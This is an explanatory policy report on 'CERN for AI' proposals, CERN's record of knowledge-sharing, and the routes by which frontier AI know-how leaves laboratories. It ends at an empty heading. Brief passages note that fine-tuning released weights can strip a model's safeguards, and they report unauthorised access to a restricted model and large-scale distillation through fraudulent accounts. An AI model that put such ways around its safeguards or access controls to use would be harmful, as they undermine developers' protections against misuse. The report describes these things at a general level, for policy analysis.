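# Whether a CERN for AI would concentrate or spread frontier AI know-how

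## What is meant by a "CERN for AI", and what counts as know-how?

A "CERN for AI" is a multinational, mainly public laboratory or programme for artificial intelligence (AI) that its supporters compare to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers, politicians and company heads have proposed such projects since 2017, and some of the proposals have little in common beyond the name. Some would follow CERN in publishing results and sending trained people back to member states, while others would keep the most capable systems inside one guarded site. The choice matters because a few companies, which compete hard for the same researchers, now hold most of the know-how behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

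Twelve European nations established CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, in 1954, according to the computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. Europe was still recovering from the war, and its physicists wanted particle accelerators that none of those countries would have paid for alone, so the governments pooled their money and shared the machines. CERN now has 25 full member states and cooperation agreements with more than 50 countries, according to *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026) from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy. Its best-known machine is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that physicists used to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

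### How the label spread

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at the 2017 AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) reports that he told the June summit that human-like AI was much further off than many believed. He then argued for the idea in a New York Times article. New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) excerpted the article on 29 July, and Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted it.

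Marcus argued that neither of the two existing ways of funding AI research would produce a breakthrough. University laboratories were, in his view, too small. A machine that could really read would need advances in language processing, knowledge representation and inference, each a lifetime's work for one group. Companies had the resources but spent them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He envied CERN's physicists their thousands of colleagues, their billions of dollars and their habit of sharing results with the world. Even OpenAI, then the largest "open" effort, had only about 50 staff. He wrote that an international mission to teach machines to read should make AI a public good.

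Marcus's 2017 case for a laboratory that would do what companies neglected is weaker now that corporate laboratories take on some of the hardest problems in science. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, called on scientists to quickly build an institutional response together. A laboratory with the ambition of the 2017 proposal would now largely be catching up with companies, unless it chose work that they still leave undone. Marcus had already moved toward such work by 2023, when he called for a CERN for AI safety in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, arguing that some safety problems are too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough for large companies.

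In Europe the idea became more industrial. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned for a "CERN for AI" since 2018, and on its *CERN for AI* page it calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure. On 18 July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, presented her political guidelines for a second term. *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, identified the CERN for AI as one of the incoming Commission's most important policy proposals. Von der Leyen made the comparison again at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* quoted her as saying, "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva." Switzerland, which hosts CERN, is outside the European Union and could not be sure of a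 place in the new scheme.

The Commission then announced mostly computing power. Its April 2025 plan proposed "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and named CERN's ambition as their inspiration (quoted in AIwire, 2025). In November 2025 it launched the pilot of RAISE, which the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) describes as a virtual institute that brings together resources for AI in science. Hoos and Irgens write in Science|Business that this is close to a play on words, because the Commission claims to have delivered a CERN for AI but has established nothing resembling one. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from an association of technical universities, summarises their alternative as a single research centre with talent, infrastructure,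 long-term public money and CERN's independence.

The label was still in use in 2026, and not only in Brussels. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an exchange from Davos that January under the heading of a CERN for AI. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He answered, "I think so," and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence (AGI) came near.

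On 2 December 2026 European governments launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the non-profit laboratory involves seven countries and combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding above €1 billion and the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), presents it as a public-private venture for "sovereign AI research".

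EFAI probably came from an earlier plan, the European Frontier AI Initiative of France, Germany and the Commission. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Frontier AI initiative*, called that plan the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that it was due to launch in late March. If the two are the same project, it started about eight months late.

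### One name for several institutions

The Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that works on the governance of AI, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. It found four different things behind it:

- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories;
- an international safety institute that tests models;
- a way to secure computing power for European competitiveness;
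- a joint project to build frontier models.

This summary of the catalogue comes from a reply under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The person who posted the reply marked it as written with the AI model Claude, so the exact counts deserve some caution. The four classes are easy to recognise in the history above. Marcus's 2017 proposal belongs to the first and the gigafactories to the third. His later proposal is closer to the second, although he wanted new safety research more than the testing of finished models. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also discussed a CERN for AI as a way to fill a gap in safety work, since countries had set up national safety institutes but no single global institution existed to promote or research safer AI.

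The fourth class contains the most ambitious plans. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) uses the label for a scientific megaproject that would centralise the training of frontier models in one facility. To explain the reasoning behind this kind of pooling, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggests in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that AI development today is like a world in which one person makes each building, without all the necessary time or expertise, because law or distrust keeps builders from teaming up. He is not certain that a CERN for AI is the right overall plan, and he warns that different design choices would produce very different institutions.

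Some uses of the term fit none of the four classes. Koukoulopoulos, for example, means an institution for doing science with AI, which need not build frontier models. There is also disagreement about physical form, and GCSP lists a centralised facility, a distributed network and a cooperative funding mechanism as possible options. In a 2023 course project, *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, Wright complained that some proposals did not make clear whether their aim was to promote safety or capabilities. Wright also warned that the analogy can give people a false sense that they know how to set up such an organisation.

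A plan's class largely determines how much knowledge it could spread. A safety institute that tests other people's models would learn a good deal about their weaknesses but perhaps little about how to build them. The LessWrong reply argues that, without a pause, a new European laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies. That is a forecast, and EFAI has yet to begin work. But if the forecast is right, such a laboratory could train many people and still have few frontier secrets to publish or lose. A project that merged the leading developers, by contrast, would start with nearly everything they know. The reply regards that merger as unrealistic and favours putting political effort into binding international limits, enforced by inspectors.

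### What counts as know-how

Frontier AI know-how is everything a group needs to build a frontier system apart from chips, power and money. It includes written methods, code, and the skill of people who have done the work before. By this definition, a gigafactory supplies chips and power but no know-how, though its users may acquire some by training models on it.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training, a long and expensive computation, sets these numbers. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, but having a copy doesn't teach them how to train a model, just as owning a recording doesn't teach someone to play the violin.

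Code and data recipes are the software that runs the training and the written record of which texts go in, in what proportions, and after what filtering. They are comparable to a restaurant's long, detailed binder of quantities, suppliers and oven times, which a good cook from another restaurant could work from after a few failures.

An algorithmic insight is a method or finding that makes training or running a model better or cheaper. It can often be explained in a few words, and once shared, it cannot be taken back. In a well-known case from 2022, DeepMind researchers published the finding that, for a fixed amount of computing, developers should increase the size of a model and the amount of its training data in equal proportion. Many developers had been building models too large for their data, and they could learn this from that one sentence.

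Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing the work alongside others. It is hard to convey in documents, so it spreads when the people who have it move elsewhere. For example, an engineer who has overseen several large training runs may notice that a small wobble in the error curve means trouble, while a newcomer with the same manual would miss it.

A single rule can affect these four very differently. A locked computer system may protect the weights without stopping a researcher from mentioning an insight over dinner. Publishing a paper shares the insight with everyone but leaves most of the tacit knowledge with the people who wrote it.

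### What "concentrate" can mean

Critics and supporters both say that a CERN for AI would concentrate something, but they often mean different things. The simplest meaning is bringing people together in one place. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes one hub for talent and between one and five separate hubs for computing, so the researchers would be in one place but the computers might be spread across several. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* defends bringing people together, arguing that frontier research benefits from having talent and computing power together.

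Whether only a few people hold the knowledge is a separate question. A project can employ thousands of people at a dozen sites and still limit each of them to the information their task requires, a practice known as compartmentalisation. Only a handful of directors would then understand the whole project.

Capability in one organisation means that only one body can train or run the most capable systems. The Future of Life Institute's single facility would bring this about if nobody else trained such systems. It could happen even if the methods were public, because rivals might lack the chips or the legal permission needed to use them.

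Decision power is concentrated when few people choose what to build and who gets it. This is separate from where the work is done, since twenty-five governments with one vote each could control a single laboratory, and one chief executive could control offices on four continents.

A laboratory can spread know-how by gathering people in one place, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory employs 300 researchers in one building on three-year contracts and replaces all of them when the contracts end. After nine years, 900 people have learned the work there, and 600 of them have been working elsewhere for at least three years, in universities and companies across its member states. Suppose a second laboratory gives its 300 researchers permanent posts, publishes nothing and loses nobody. Both laboratories have 300 researchers at any given time, but three times as many people have learned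 the work at the first.

The result depends on what the leavers learned and where they went. If the first laboratory compartmentalised its work, each of the 600 left knowing only a fragment of it. If most of them joined the same two companies because no others had enough chips to use their skills, knowledge spread but capability stayed concentrated.

Whether a CERN for AI would concentrate or spread frontier know-how thus depends partly on what would leave the laboratory through publications, released weights and departing staff, and who would receive it. It also depends on how the laboratory would affect competition for researchers elsewhere. The laboratory might act as a talent-race damper, an institution that reduces how hard AI developers compete for people or how much that competition speeds up development. It might also become another bidder for the same few thousand specialists, or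 train researchers whom companies then recruit.

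## How does CERN itself spread knowledge, and how much?

Article II of the CERN Convention, the treaty that CERN's founding states signed in 1953, requires the laboratory's results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". It also limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work, and excludes work for military requirements.

"Generally available" means available to everyone, including people whose governments pay nothing. By contrast, the convention of the joint European organisation for space rockets, which began work in the 1960s, promised free access only to its member states.

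Read strictly, CERN's rule covers the results of experiments and theory. It does not mention magnet designs or the code that runs a detector. In practice, though, "results" has over time come to include the know-how and technology behind the laboratory's machines and computing, according to *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study that two consultancies carried out for CERN.

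CERN's founders had just lived through a war in which governments made much of nuclear physics secret. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who did much of the organising for CERN, began his career in Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, which broke up in the late 1930s as members left for North America. The writer Seifert, who wants Europe to build a CERN for AI, recounts that Amaldi gave up fission research in 1942 to stay out of the war effort. In 1946 Fermi offered him a professorship in Chicago, but Amaldi turned it down, shocked by the secrecy that military interest had brought to Fermi's work. He kept trying to rebuild Italian physics on a tight budget while talented colleagues left for the United States, and he came to see a shared European accelerator, free of military involvement, as a way to keep them.

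Idealism was probably not the only reason. According to Seifert, the American physicist Isidor Rabi, who took the proposal to UNESCO in 1950, also wanted to tie West Germany into Europe and slow European work on nuclear weapons. A big physics laboratory without test reactors would serve both aims, and American scientists could use its findings too. Seifert spent about 20 hours on research and jokingly calls his essay close to propaganda, so his reading of American motives is a guess. But it fits the Convention's text. The founding states could promise to publish everything partly because they had kept the most sensitive work out of the laboratory.

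### Papers, data and designs

Rosemberg and colleagues count 160,860 publications from CERN's research between 1989 and 2024, or about 4,468 a year. These include journal articles, conference papers, reports, theses and slides, and most are free to read. Their authors came from 4,654 institutions in 128 countries. A typical result therefore has co-authors in many places who know how the team obtained it, so a reader with questions can often find one nearby.

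Other researchers use this work heavily. CERN's journal articles drew an average of 38.8 citations, compared with 22.4 for nuclear and high-energy physics as a whole. Some of that gap probably arises because the largest collaborations have thousands of authors who cite their own earlier papers. Most of the use is scientific. About 83% of the publications concern physics and its instruments, and only 2% are mainly about computing. Rosemberg and colleagues traced some 372,500 later publications that cite CERN's work, while CERN (2026) reports just over 1,300 patent applications that cite it.

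CERN's experiments release data more slowly than papers. They recorded 252 petabytes of raw data in 2025, and CERN now stores more than an exabyte (a million terabytes) from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2020, the four main LHC collaborations adopted a policy of starting to release research-quality data about five years after collecting it. This gives the people who built a detector the first chance at a discovery and lets outsiders check or reuse the data later.

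CERN also gives away tools. Its *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) justifies releasing code as part of the laboratory's mission to maximise the effect of its science and know-how on society. The policy builds on an earlier task force's recommendation on open-source licences. Indico, CERN's program for organising conferences, runs on 300 servers in 52 countries. More than 300,000 researchers use Zenodo, CERN's free archive for papers and data. CERN also publishes the hardware designs for White Rabbit, which precisely synchronises clocks on distant machines, and 22 partners have joined the collaboration that promotes it.

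Some knowledge moves under contract instead. CERN signed 89 knowledge-transfer contracts in 2025, including 32 for joint research and development, 28 for licensing and 15 for services or consultancy. An earlier partnership involved neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. CERN's physicists had learned to compress these networks to run very fast in detector electronics. CEVA, a company that designs signal-processing technology, could have read their papers, but it chose to work with the physicists to adapt the method to low-power chips. CEVA has since put algorithms from the project into products that it licenses to Samsung, Sony and Intel, among others.

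### Staff, students and visitors

Most people who do research at CERN are not its employees. The laboratory builds and runs the accelerators, while universities and institutes elsewhere pay most of the scientists who use them. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Group | Number | Tie to CERN |
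|---|---|---|
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 2,575 | Employees, 35% of them on limited-duration contracts |
| Fellows and graduates | 1,235 | Early-career employees on temporary contracts |
| Doctoral, technical and administrative students | 441 | Placements during their studies |
| Users | 12,639 | Visiting researchers, whom their home institutes pay |

CERN's users outnumber its staff by about five to one. They come from some 950 institutions in more than 80 countries and include roughly 70% of the world's particle physicists, according to Rosemberg and colleagues. Some visit occasionally, and others spend more than half their time at the laboratory. A worldwide network of computing centres shares the data, so users can do much of the analysis at their home institutions.

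This arrangement spreads tacit knowledge without anyone changing jobs. A physicist from Ljubljana who spends a summer repairing a detector takes what she has learned back to her students and colleagues in the autumn. She stays on her university's staff throughout, and CERN does not pay her salary.

CERN's staff rotate less than its reputation suggests. About two thirds hold indefinite contracts, a share that has barely changed since 2019. More than three quarters of staff work in engineering and technical jobs, where experience with a particular machine matters a lot. Staff on fixed-term contracts may also be able to stay. For example, a recent CERN job advert offers a three-year contract with the possibility, under certain conditions, of applying for an indefinite post. CERN thus keeps a permanent core of people who know how to run the accelerators, while others come and go.

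Turnover is much higher among fellows and graduates. The Graduate Programme drew more than 18,000 applicants in 2025, and 482 graduates joined. One such post, *HR Data Analyst*, was open only to nationals of member or associate member states who were within a few years of their degree and had never held a fellow or graduate contract at CERN. The last condition prevents people from holding these contracts back to back. The number of fellows and graduates grew by 54 over the year, so if nobody else entered the group, about 430 people must have left it, about twice the 218 staff CERN hired.

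Doctoral students are the largest group in training. At the end of 2025, 3,677 were working on CERN experiments. CERN's own doctoral programme had 258, and the rest belonged to universities that chose and supervised them. In a brochure for its proposed next collider, CERN estimates that about 5,500 students, technicians and early-career researchers are in training at any time, and that most later move to industry, applied science or public institutions.

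For a CERN for AI, outside users may matter more than staff contracts. Even if a laboratory copied CERN's three-year contracts, it could spread little know-how without outside users. If thousands of visitors worked there and then went home, it could spread a great deal even with an entirely permanent staff. But those visitors would have to be free to discuss their work at home, or their universities would gain little from it.

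### What people take with them when they leave

More than 7,800 members of the CERN Alumni Network have left CERN. In October 2025, 26% of all the network's members worked in research or education and 23% in computer hardware, software and services. Another 5% worked in electrical and electronic manufacturing, and about 4% each in banking, management consulting (grouped with think tanks and public relations), aerospace, and mechanical or industrial engineering. Rosemberg and colleagues note that these shares include some people still at CERN.

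The alumni network's figures show that thousands of people have taken experience from CERN into other work, and that computing has received more of them than any other industry. They don't show that three quarters of those who leave CERN also leave research, because people choose whether to join the network. A physicist who moves from CERN to a university stays among old colleagues and may see less need to join than someone who moves to a bank, which would lower the share of members in research. On the other hand, current CERN personnel probably raise that share.

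Rosemberg and colleagues' 2025 survey used replies from 982 of the 10,394 network members who received it, about 9%. Of these, 95% said CERN had helped their careers and 42% called its influence significant or fundamental. People with fond memories of CERN are more likely to respond. Giacomelli's 2019 survey covered experimental physicists who had left high-energy physics. Rosemberg and colleagues report that 70% of its respondents believed their time at CERN had greatly helped them get their current job.

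80% of respondents said they had made much use in other jobs of what they learned about working in multicultural teams, and 70% said the same of their experience in multidisciplinary teams. Only 32% had made much use of concepts from high-energy physics, and another 32% had not used them at all.

So people leave CERN mainly with a way of working. A bank that hires a former CERN physicist gets someone who can handle large datasets in a large team, but it has no use for their knowledge of colliders. By contrast, a company could immediately use what a former employee of a public frontier AI laboratory knew about AI itself.

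On average, survey respondents estimated that they earned 4% more, within a range of 2% to 6%, than people with a similar education who had not spent time at CERN. They expected an advantage of 5% in the long run. Only 437 people gave the first estimate, and each had to guess what they would have earned without CERN. Earlier studies found an advantage of between 5% and 13%.

Delugas and colleagues tried to improve on such guesses in 2025 with the methods labour economists use to estimate the return on schooling. According to Rosemberg and colleagues, they found that early-career researchers earned 7% more a year after an average of 3.4 years of training at CERN. They attribute the gain mostly to new skills and less to CERN's prestige. All these estimates are complicated by selection, because CERN accepts fewer than 3 in 100 applicants to its Graduate Programme, and those it accepts would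 probably have earned good salaries elsewhere. A gain of 4% to 7% is believable but modest, and far smaller than what an AI company might offer for frontier experience.

### What suppliers learn

CERN buys a lot of equipment that nobody has made before, so the companies that make it have to learn how. From 1999 to 2024 it placed more than 1.3 million orders, worth 14 billion Swiss francs, with over 30,000 suppliers in 92 countries. Most orders were small, but about half of the money went to contracts above 400,000 francs, mainly for high-tech components.

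Rosemberg and colleagues studied 815 companies that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 and had at least one order above 10,000 francs. They matched each with similar firms that had never supplied CERN, based on country, industry, type of company and size in the year before the first order, and compared how the two groups developed. The suppliers' stock of patents grew 15% more, and their intangible assets, such as software and development work, grew 63% more. Turnover rose by an extra 14% and employment by 13%.

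The timing makes a real effect more plausible. Intangible assets rose within a year of the first order and the extra patents appeared after about four years, roughly as one would expect if firms first invested in learning and then invented something. But matching can only balance measured characteristics. A company with an unusually good engineering team might both win a CERN order and file more patents, and its balance sheet from the previous year might not show how good the team was. Some of the 15% could come from CERN's skill at picking suppliers.

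Some of what suppliers gain from CERN is reputation rather than knowledge. In a 2024 survey of 1,569 suppliers, 502 replied. Of those, 72% reported better technical expertise, 48% had developed new products, and 54% had reached new markets. Rosemberg and colleagues attribute the new markets mainly to CERN's reputation as a customer. Advafab, a Finnish maker of radiation sensors, says that the work improved its production processes and that having CERN as a client helped it win others.

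A CERN for AI would probably teach its suppliers less than CERN does. It would spend much of its money on finished chips from a few manufacturers that already lead their field. Those companies would have little to learn from it unless it ordered new kinds of hardware.

### Where the spreading stops

Anyone can read about the LHC, but the machine is fixed at one site near Geneva. Physicists who want to work with its beams need access to that site, and CERN's member states decide on what terms other countries take part.

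Russia's case shows how much depends on that access. After the invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council decided to end cooperation with Russia, and the agreement expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their place in the laboratory's work. They can still read every open paper, but they can no longer help build and run the detectors as members of a Russian institute, which is where much of the tacit knowledge lies. Unlike access to papers, which a publication rule protects, a visiting researcher's position depends on diplomacy. By contrast, the member states supported Ukraine by covering its 2025 contribution of about one million francs.

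Member states also get different amounts back. CERN tracks this through "industrial return", which compares a country's share of orders with its share of the budget. In 2025, 10 countries had a balanced return on industrial services and 25 had a poor one. Returns on supplies were better, with two countries having a very poor return, down from nine in 2021. Some of the imbalance is hard to remove because work such as site maintenance favours firms near the laboratory in France and Switzerland.

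Policy can change who gets jobs more easily than who gets contracts. CERN's annual report describes an effort to hire from under-represented states, whose share of new staff rose from 21% to 38% in one year. Their nationals also received 34% of graduate offers, up from 27%. A CERN for AI with 20 or 30 members would face the same complaints, and CERN's record suggests that it could influence who gets trained more than where contracts go.

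Countries outside CERN's membership also benefit from its spending. Their firms win only 2% to 3% of CERN's orders, but about 13% of the resulting economic value ends up in those countries because CERN's direct suppliers buy parts from abroad. This is a minor problem for a particle physics laboratory, but governments might mind more if they had paid for an AI laboratory in order to depend less on foreign companies.

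### The agreement with Mistral

CERN is now bringing a commercial AI developer into its own research. On 15 October 2026 it announced a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that builds large AI models and releases the weights of many of them. They want to train a "Large Physics Model" on billions of simulated proton collisions. Today a chain of specialised programs turns detector signals into a list of particles. The new model would replace the whole chain, and could also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for new detectors. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that the partners disclosed no timeline or budget.

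The public announcement contains nothing about publication, licensing or ownership, so it is unclear who would own the weights, whether outsiders could download them, or whether Mistral could use the methods in its commercial products. The nearest thing to a commitment is a remark by Enrica Porcari, CERN's Chief Information Officer, about AI capabilities that can "serve the whole physics community and be shared". Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, also plans to introduce Mistral's system, but its notice, *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, contains no terms either.

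If CERN physicists use the model to measure a particle, the measurement is plainly a result, and Article II requires them to publish it. It is much less clear whether the weights of a model that a company helped to train are also a "result". The wider meaning that CERN now gives the word would favour release, but a contract with Mistral could still reserve part of the work, as CERN's licences and joint research agreements with other companies may already do.

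CERN and Mistral could learn from each other. CERN brings data, physics and computing, and Mistral brings experience in training large models, which CERN mostly lacks. If physicists and company engineers train the model together, some of that experience will pass to CERN's fellows and students, who will take it home within a few years. If Mistral's engineers train the model alone and hand it over, CERN will gain a useful tool but learn little about making one. The final terms on staffing may therefore matter as much as the licence. The project is a small, early test of whether CERN can keep sharing knowledge as it usually does when it works with an AI company, though a model for collisions is not a frontier system.

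### Why openness was cheap for CERN

CERN has lost very little by being open, more because of the nature of particle physics than because of the wording of Article II. It has no product to protect, it does no weapons work, and nobody can copy its main machine from a paper.

CERN's accounts illustrate the first reason. In 2025 it had revenues of 1,438 million francs. Member states contributed 1,228 million, or about 85%, and knowledge transfer brought in 4 million, less than 0.3%. CERN loses no customers when it publishes a measurement of the Higgs boson, because nobody was going to buy it, but people do pay to use frontier AI models. A public laboratory could run on government funding and give its models away, so this obstacle is partly a matter of choice. The models would still have commercial value, though, and taxpayers in the member states might ask why companies elsewhere should get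 them for free.

CERN's founders dealt with the weapons problem by choosing its subject carefully, since they could leave out reactors and still have a complete programme of accelerator physics. Later nuclear projects that did share sensitive technology had more difficulty. The dangerous parts of general-purpose AI are harder to separate. Developers can leave some dangerous material out of a model's training data, but the programming skill that nearly every user wants also helps attackers find flaws in software. An AI laboratory could sincerely commit by treaty to do no military work, and an army might still find its published models useful.

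CERN and a CERN for AI would differ most in how easily others could copy their work. A detailed description of the LHC does not help anyone who lacks a 27-kilometre tunnel, thousands of superconducting magnets and the people to run them. Frontier training has a similar barrier in chips and power, so most readers of a paper on training methods could not build a frontier system from it. That barrier does not protect model weights, because running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one.

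The barrier is also lower for some than for others. CERN has no rival with a bigger collider that could make better use of its findings, but several AI companies already have enormous data centres. They could apply a published insight sooner and on a larger scale than the universities and small states that openness is meant to help. A laboratory that published everything would spread its written knowledge widely but might still strengthen the companies already ahead.

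CERN's conditions hold much better for some kinds of AI work than for others. A model that reconstructs particle collisions has few buyers and no obvious military use, so publishing it would risk little more than publishing a physics paper. Research on how to test models may also be fairly safe to share, although a description of a weakness can help people exploit it. An AI project that applied CERN's publication rule to frontier training would take on commercial and military risks that CERN has never faced.

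## How does know-how leave an AI laboratory?

A CERN for AI that chose secrecy over CERN's publication rule would still lose know-how, as secretive AI companies do now. Know-how leaves through papers, released weights, models' answers to users, staff who change jobs, and theft. Rivals also rediscover methods on their own, so a laboratory can lose its lead without a leak.

### What developers still publish

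A paper can spread an algorithmic insight, sometimes with code, to everyone within hours. Leading developers used to publish even their most important methods. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power behind it, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategic papers on generative AI by six months. CERN's experiments withhold their data for longer, five years, but an AI method can lose much of its commercial value in six months.

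The leading companies still publish safety tests of new models, research on how to control and understand them, and applications to science. These papers describe what a model can do and where it fails, but rarely how to train one. The most detailed accounts of large training runs now tend to come from developers that also release their models' weights, many of them Chinese. For example, DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model covers the network design, the low-precision arithmetic that saved computing time, and the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours that training took.

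### Released weights

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its full capability spreads on the day of release, but most of the method behind it stays with the developer. Users cannot rebuild such a model from scratch without its training code and data (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. By contrast, Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, though that model was not at the frontier.

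People who download a model's weights can train it further on their own examples without the recipe. This costs little and can remove the model's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the weights, and a licence gives it little control over distant users. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. The Centre for Future Generations lists several reasons companies still release weights: they believe in open science, they hope outsiders will find safety problems, and a free model can weaken a rival's paid one or raise demand for their other products.

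How far open-weight models trail closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well as each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

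Averages over longer periods are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open and closed models on each day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was statistically clearly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI's earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete.

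Open models lag further behind the frontier on questions that their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests. Hacking skill also takes longer to spread. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind. That August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI safety institute.

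All these figures measure time from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, a company may have had an equally good private model earlier, so its real technical lead is probably longer. The figures suggest that a laboratory that kept its weights secret would have roughly three to ten months after a release before someone else released an open model of similar ability. They combine every way rivals catch up, including their own work, so they do not measure how much depended on know-how from the leader.

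### What rivals learn from a model's answers

A rival with neither the weights nor the recipe can still learn from a model's output. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. This transfers behaviour, such as a way of working through a mathematical problem, but does not reveal how the stronger model's developer produced that behaviour.

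Know-how can leave a laboratory very quickly through the text its models write. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to teach step-by-step reasoning to much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Weeks later Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model (*s1: Simple test-time scaling*). The training run took 26 minutes on 16 chips. But the student model already knew a lot of mathematics, and the examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge in longer reasoning, so a weak starting model would have gained much less.

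Companies accuse each other of doing this without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and a count of exchanges does not measure how much they improved a rival's model. But if the account is right, this practice is part of the reason open-weight models lag so little.

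A laboratory can limit this kind of learning by serving fewer people, if it can keep others out. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited test of its Mythos model, which it believed could enable dangerous cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a report that a small group from a private online forum gained access the same day and then used the model regularly. These users could collect the model's answers, but nobody reported that they had copied its weights. If a CERN for AI gave universities access to a closed model, each university would be another place where outsiders could gain access.

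### People changing jobs

Departing staff take both insights and tacit knowledge with them, and the other routes carry tacit knowledge poorly. How fast this helps a rival depends on where they go. Someone who joins a company with a large data centre can suggest a better setting for a training run in the first week. People who start a company must first find money and chips. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. The group included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out how model performance improves with size. Anthropic released Claude about two years later, in March 2023.

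Trade-secret law protects specific confidential information but does not stop people from using their general skill, so the cases that reach court usually concern files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors said he had moved confidential files to a personal account while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software Google uses to run its AI data centres, so they held infrastructure know-how rather than a finished model. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

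Companies have also sued over staff who left for a competitor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused a former engineer of copying confidential material about its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version. A remembered insight is harder to trace than copied files because it usually leaves no record, and the employer must then prove that the rival did not think of it independently.

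### Where employers can make people wait

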